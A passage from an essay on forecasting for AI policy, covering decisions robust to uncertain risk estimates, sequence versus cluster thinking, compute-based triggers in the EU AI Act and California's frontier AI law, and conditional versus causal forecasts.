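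A better reply is that some decisions are the same across the whole disputed range. In 1940, for example, an aircraft could carry the bomb whether the critical mass was 0.6 or 46 kilograms. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government would pay for it if it prevented at least one chance in 10,000 of extinction. The measure would prevent 3.8 chances in 10,000 on the superforecasters' estimate and 30 on the experts', so it passes on both. If it cost ten times as much and had to prevent ten chances in 10,000, it would pass only on the experts' estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is persuasive for such expensive measures. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

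### One model or many considerations

Karnofsky described two ways of using such estimates in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts the resulting conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers what several perspectives imply about the decision and limits the weight of any that are very uncertain. This limit prevents a tiny probability of an enormous benefit from dominating the decision, as it can in sequence thinking. Karnofsky considered sequence thinking better for generating ideas and cluster thinking better for making final decisions.

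The Frisch–Peierls estimate supports sequence thinking, which relies on a single chain of reasoning. Few physicists expected a usable bomb, so cluster thinking, which weighs many perspectives, would probably have led to the calculation being dismissed. Cluster thinking would have done better on population growth, because demographers had good reasons to doubt the 1960 equation. Hickman's forecast about Xi Jinping, which she made by multiplying her guesses, would also have been better if she had given more weight to what other forecasters thought.

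Adding perspectives does not help if they all share an error, as most forecasts of American energy use in the year 2000 did. In 2020, someone weighing the evidence on advanced AI would have found that Cotra's model and the survey of leading AI scientists agreed on a date around 2050. The agreement was reassuring, but the date now looks late. Neither method was clearly more accurate in these cases, which are also too few and too famous to be a fair sample.

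In 1940, James Chadwick took the calculation seriously enough to measure its most doubtful input. This was a much smaller step than building a bomb or dropping the idea, and it did not require him to choose between the methods.

### Laws triggered by training compute

Some AI laws use a rough model based on training compute to decide which AI models need extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish a report when releasing it. Developers with more than $500 million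 in yearly revenue have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

Both laws are based on a model in which more compute brings more capability, and more capability brings more danger. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can test the system yet. But as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls while the legal threshold stays the same. Suppose a certain capability took 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025, when California's governor signed the law. By December 2026, developers would need about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same capability if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵, close to the European threshold, if it falls sixfold.

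This is already happening. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so California's law does not require release reports for them, however capable they are. Anthropic still has the law's company-wide duties if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but a rival whose models all stayed below it would have none. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also bring a model below it under the same rules, so the European law depends less on its threshold.

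Overestimating the compute needed for training could be a bigger problem for international agreements. backslashN describes a proposal that would let researchers publish new algorithms freely because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so training with 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days takes about 32,000 chips. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200, and a cluster of that size is much easier to hide.

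Other triggers also have weaknesses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms lower the loss, so it captures progress that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the source of much recent improvement.

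Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which applies when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that July's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A threshold of a twofold speedup is hard to apply when reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

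### "What happens if we do this?"

Most forecasts that have been scored predict what will happen, but policy-makers usually want to know what would happen if a government passed a law or a company stopped training larger models. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome in the futures where the policy occurs, from causal forecasts, which estimate how much the policy itself changes that probability.

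A policy can reduce risk even when the forecast risk is higher with the policy than without it. Suppose that half of all possible futures are dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and half are safe, with a 2 per cent chance. Pausing AI development halves the risk in both, and governments pause in 80 per cent of the dangerous futures and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The chance of catastrophe is then 9 per cent in futures with a pause and about 5 per cent in those without. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a reader could easily conclude from them that pausing is harmful.

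There is little evidence that either kind is accurate. Automated forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions. People can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. If a warning prompts action that prevents a disaster, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without that action.

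Causal forecasts are even harder, because nobody observes the same world with and without the policy. A forecaster can combine many conditional forecasts to hold other things equal. In the example above, separating dangerous futures from safe ones would reveal the true effect. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out the variable that matters. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, and that no studies show how well it works.

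The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times. Good results would be encouraging, though AI policy lacks the fixed rules of a game.

Companies could run experiments on parts of the problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much their progress slows when compute is scarce. Modelers could use the measured slowdown to estimate how a limit on compute would affect AI research, but they would still have to guess how rival companies and governments would respond.
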